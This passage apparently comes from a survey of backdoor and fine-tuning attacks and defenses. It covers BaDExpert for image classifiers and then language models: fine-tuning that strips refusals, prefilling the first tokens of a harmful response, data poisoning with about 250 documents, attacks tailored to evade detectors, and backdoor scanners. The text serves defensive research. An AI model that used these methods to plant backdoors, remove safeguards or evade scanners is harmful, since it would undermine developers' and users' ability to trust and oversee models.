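Here is an example with invented numbers. The suspect model correctly labels a photograph "cat". The repaired copy gives "cat" a confidence of 0.80, while the expert, which has lost most of its ability to recognize cats, gives it 0.10. The score is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. With the trigger added, the suspect model predicts "airplane". The repaired copy gives "airplane" 0.05 and the expert gives it 0.95, so the score is about 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the plain photograph and rejects the one with the trigger. The comparison also tolerates some error in either copy. If the expert had kept more of its ability to recognize cats and given "cat" 0.50, the score would be 1.6 and the plain photograph would still pass.

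A statistical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, supports using a ratio. If the two confidences were the true probabilities of the label for clean and for backdoored inputs, no other test could catch more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Neural networks' confidences are seldom that reliable, so the experiments used an adjusted version. With R for the repaired copy's confidence and E for the expert's, it is

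score = min( R / (γE), (1 − E) / (γ − R) ), with γ = 0.5

If R is γ or more, a tiny positive number replaces the second denominator. The adjusted scores in the example are 16 and about 0.11. A defender can score the reserved clean images and choose the threshold that wrongly flags, say, 1% of them.

### How well BaDExpert works

Xie and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random trigger-carrying input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection 100%. Over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert averaged 99.0%, and the best of the four other detectors averaged 83.5%. With false alarms fixed at 1%, BaDExpert cut average attack success from 97.2% to 5.1%. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points when each rejected clean image counted as an error.

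The table compares it with some older defenses. The last column covers Qi and Xie's own subnet replacement attack. NAD (neural attention distillation) retrains the suspect model to imitate a fine-tuned copy.

| Defense | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Success of subnet replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Fine-Pruning | 82.1% | 65.2% | 100.0% |
| STRIP | 83.9% | 48.7% | 88.1% |
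| Neural Cleanse | 92.8% | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| NAD | 86.1% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| BaDExpert | 92.3% | 5.1% | 0.4% |

NAD stopped nearly as many attacks but lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Neural Cleanse kept accuracy high and removed the replaced subnet, which it had failed to do in the 2021 tests, but it did little against several triggers that cover the whole image. BaDExpert's weakest result was 16.3% attack success against the Dynamic attack, which gives each image a different trigger.

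On ImageNet, with about 6,000 reserved images, attack success fell to 4.9% or less and accuracy dropped by only 0.1 points. Detection was less reliable with very small clean sets. For the Blend attack on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 99.2% with 2,000 images to 91.2% with 200 and 72.9% with 100. Detection was also weaker, at 92.3%, for a "natural" backdoor, a pattern that fools a network even though nobody planted it. Such a pattern arises from the ordinary task, so it is harder to separate from that task.

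Xie and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defense. The attacker follows the published recipe to build a backdoor expert, then optimizes a new trigger that activates the suspect model but not the expert. The paper's main results give an average AUROC of 87.0% for this attack. That figure covers eight settings of a version based on BadNets, and the appendix has worse ones:

| Tailored attack | Attack success without a defense | AUROC | Trigger size |
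|---|---|---|---|
| Based on BadNets, average | 73.5% | 87.0% | 16.9 |
| Based on BadNets, lowest AUROC | 94.5% | 57.2% | 59.8 |
| Based on Blend, average | 68.9% | 57.6% | 34.9 |
| Based on Blend, lowest AUROC | 96.7% | 36.4% | 59.1 |

An AUROC of 36.4% is worse than guessing, because the filter tends to rate the attacker's images as less suspicious than clean ones. Xie and colleagues stress that the attacker needs a more visible trigger to do this. The size in the table is the trigger's opacity summed over all pixels, so 59.1 is equivalent to completely covering about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image. A person might notice that, but many classifiers run without anyone looking at the images. The defense is therefore much weaker against an attacker who knows about BaDExpert than one would expect from the 87.0%.

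Xie and colleagues state that BaDExpert has no certified guarantee, which would be a proof that no attack of a given kind can succeed. The results above also come from the defenses' own designers, and other researchers found that Confusion Training fails against Narcissus. *TED++* (2025) names two newer input filters, IBD-PSC and TED, as the most effective recent defenses. It recommends input filters for models that someone else trained because this kind of defense needs little computation.

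## Fine-tuned language models and models from third parties (2023 to 2026)

Language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their makers also train them to refuse harmful requests. By 2023, outsiders could adapt these models for their own purposes. Meta had released the weights of its Llama-2 models and recommended fine-tuning them, and OpenAI had just begun letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on uploaded data. The Princeton researchers asked whether models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning.

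Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now long outdated, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the scores before and after fine-tuning. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The starting scores vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

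| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, average score | GPT-3.5 Turbo, responses scored 5 | Llama-2, average score | Llama-2, responses scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.13 → 4.75 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 1.06 → 3.58 | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.13 → 4.82 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 1.06 → 4.54 | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |

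Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened safety less, but it affects users who did not intend to weaken it. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further.

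Screening the uploaded data can't prevent this, since Alpaca contains nothing that a filter should reject. Adding safety examples helps more. When the researchers mixed 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses that scored 5 was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, still far above the original 1.8%.

Unlike a backdoor, this general loss of safety needs no trigger, so a test like the 330 instructions reveals it. A backdoored model keeps refusing such instructions until the trigger appears, and the 2023 study found that it can pass a safety audit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call the general loss "safety alignment drift" and note that one attack can cause both drift and a backdoor. In their tests, harmless fine-tuning data could compromise the safety of models trained to follow instructions.

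### Safety training that reaches only the first few words

The group's next step was to look for a cause. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which appeared at ICLR in 2025, argue that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. Let x be a harmful request and h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on the tokens of a harmful response. Its probability is

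P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The second factor can stay as high as it was before safety training, in which case anything that gets the model past its first word of refusal also bypasses the safeguard.

The version of Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the test instructions. The rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version almost never gave harmful responses on its own, but it did so 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful response. The two versions' next-token probabilities differed most in the first few tokens.

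Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example responses don't write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for responses it produces, which soon all begin with a refusal. Fine-tuning can undo such a narrow change quickly. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the opening tokens changed most.

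One remedy is to train the model on the missing cases, which are responses that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Training on 256 such examples reduced the 42.1% to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break the model, though often less completely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) pursues the same aim by changing the order of the training examples. In its experiments, this method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

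### Fine-tuning with the opening words held in place

The other remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. Let π(yₜ) be the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of a training response, given everything before it, and let π₀(yₜ) be the same probability in the original model. The constrained objective is

loss = − Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log[ π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ) ] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

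The constant βₜ sets how tightly the loss holds each position to the original model. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the objective multiplies the training signal at each token by

wₜ = 2σ( −βₜ · log[ π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ) ] )

At the start π equals π₀, so every token has a weight of 1. Once training has made a token about 7.4 times as likely (a difference of 2 in log probability), its weight is 0.04 if it is among the second to fifth tokens and 0.90 if it comes later. The opening words soon stop changing, while the rest of the response can still adapt to the new task.

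The table gives the share of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Fine-tuning data | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Backdoor data, tested with the trigger | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Math problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The quality score for summaries fell slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1, and math accuracy fell more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. Google's Gemma model lost no math accuracy, and its backdoor worked only 1.9% of the time.

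These results support both the proposed cause and the remedy, because constraining the first five tokens prevented most of the damage. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can choose to apply this constraint, but an attacker with a copy of the weights will use the ordinary objective. The backdoor in this test also had to change the opening words of a response to turn refusals into answers. The constraint would probably be less effective against a backdoor that puts a flaw in the middle of an otherwise normal program, because that backdoor would not need to change the opening words.

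### A backdoor that the provider plants

A provider can also use a backdoor to protect the model. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) developed this idea. The work was led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Qi is the fourth of its ten authors, and Mittal is not among them.

The provider adds a few safety examples, harmful questions with refusals, to the customer's data and puts a secret string k of 150 random tokens in front of each one's system prompt. If s is the system prompt, u the user's message and a the answer, the fine-tuning minimizes

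− Σ log P(a | s, u) over the customer's data − Σ log P(a | k + s, u) over the safety examples

The model learns to associate the secret string with refusing harmful requests. The provider then adds the string to every conversation, where the customer cannot see or remove it.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples and measured the share of harmful questions the models did not refuse. For Llama-2, the share rose from 3.3% to 94.9%. Adding 11 ordinary safety examples reduced it to 34.9%, and adding the secret string to the same 11 examples reduced it to 3.6%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 75.6%, and the safety examples reduced it to 60.0% without the string and 14.9% with it. Like the constrained objective, this defense requires a provider who controls the model, because anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the string out.

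### Safeguards in models that anyone can modify

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning by an attacker who has the model's weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two of them, RepNoise and TAR (tamper attack resistance). RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful material resemble random noise. TAR removes knowledge useful for weapons in a similar way, then trains the model to resist relearning it. TAR's designers reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

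The Princeton and Google researchers tested RepNoise with the original model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the fine-tuning examples. At two of the learning rates, the worst of five shuffled runs produced a model almost as harmful as one without the defense. TAR also failed in some runs with different random seeds. Other small changes, such as a different implementation of the same training procedure or a slightly different prompt in the final test, could make the defenses look much weaker.

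The original figures were reproducible, but they covered too little. An attacker can repeat an attack many times and needs only one success, so the worst run is more informative than the average. Qi and colleagues compare a good claim about a defense to a safe's rating, which certifies that the safe resists an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. They acknowledge that these defenses may still make attacks harder.

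Testing has since become more systematic. *TamperBench* (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters the data before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If the model never learns something, fine-tuning has less to bring back. This may help against misuse of dangerous knowledge, but it wouldn't keep out a backdoor whose poison samples look harmless enough to pass the filter.

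### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, where outsiders can add or edit pages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples for large models as for small ones. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter and the rest on half or twice that amount.

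At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Similarly, when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned with a fixed number of poison samples, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and of little use to an attacker, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language. Updates from honest participants similarly weaken the backdoors in federated learning that Neurotoxin was designed to prolong. The study therefore shows that planting a backdoor takes little data, but not that the backdoor would last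 in a finished product.

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

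They explain it with a simple regression, which can be reduced to two unknowns. Let a be the part of the German habit that the model links to the task of listing numbers, and b the part it links to the name:

poisoned lists: a + b = 1

clean lists: a = 0

The poisoned lists alone don't determine how the habit is divided, and training tends to assign it to the task, so it doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists rule out that assignment and leave b = 1. The same thing happened in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where adding 9,000 clean digits raised the backdoor's success on digits from other classes from 9.8% to 60.5%. Unlike these clean digits, the correctly labeled images in Adaptive-Blend carried the trigger, so they weakened its backdoor.

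Souly and colleagues may have seen little effect from extra clean data because their fine-tuning sets already included this contrast by pairing harmful requests that lacked the trigger with refusals. A defender who fine-tunes a trial model on a suspicious batch alone can therefore miss the backdoor. The test has to include the data that the batch will be mixed with.

### Scanning a finished language model

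Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for downloaded models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues present it in full in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). The scanner relies on three regularities. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poison samples and will repeat parts of them when prompted with chat formatting markers. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less varied. An incomplete trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact one. The scanner collects leaked text, picks out recurring fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects.

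*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that give a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less reliable when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms. Broader triggers are also a problem for the scanner's first step, which relies on the model leaking its trigger in its outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor in a model whose trigger involves an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. This experiment didn't test the whole scanner, but the scanner can only rank triggers that leak.

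Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters for *ToxScreen*, the largest comparison so far. Their defender has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. Three methods that optimize a prompt step by step never found the planted trigger, only general-purpose prompts that break the model's safeguards with or without a backdoor. Trying about 24,000 candidate tokens one by one did find the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the true trigger among the candidates. A real defender couldn't be sure of doing that, especially for a trigger of several words. Some of the backdoors also respond to a topic and have no trigger word. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

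Like the image defenses, reading the weights directly has difficulty with an attacker who knows the method. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered a token of the trigger from 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running the models. Against an attacker who adapted to the method, it recovered none in 16 attempts, and the attacker's success rate did not fall.

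### Whether the image defenses carry over

Neither Confusion Training nor BaDExpert appears to have a published version for text generation. Qi and colleagues extended Confusion Training to malware detection, but this is still a classification task. Both defenses depend on class labels because they mislabel clean examples and then check the network's predictions.

A text generator has no short list of labels to shuffle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and many may be good answers to the same question. The checking step looks easier to adapt, because a defender could compare the probabilities that two copies of a model assign to each token of the same response. Producing the wrong answers is harder, because training on random text would damage the model's ability to write, which a backdoor that produces fluent text also depends on.

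The methods could still work when a model's output can be reduced to a few options. Some of the ToxScreen models only label messages as safe or unsafe, and a defender could shuffle those labels as before. For backdoors that switch off refusals, a defender might train a copy of the model to refuse every request, even harmless ones, and look for inputs that it still answers. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would miss backdoors that have other effects.

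Some evidence supports the underlying assumption that a model stores the backdoor apart from its ordinary skills. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and found internal features that distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the researchers knew the triggers, and a defender would have to find these features without knowing the triggers. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the language switch, so finding one doesn't guarantee a way to remove the backdoor.

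*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) points to another problem for defenses that look for separate clusters. In its tests, adding a trigger to a harmful request moved the model's representation of that request close to those of harmless ones, so a defender who compares incoming prompts with ordinary traffic might see nothing unusual.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) may be the work most similar to the Princeton approach, as it also uses deliberate training to counter an unknown backdoor. The defender plants a second, known backdoor in a text-generating model and uses the internal mechanisms that the two share to remove the unknown one. This method needs no labels, but it works only if the two backdoors share mechanisms, and an attacker who knows about the defense could try to build one that doesn't.
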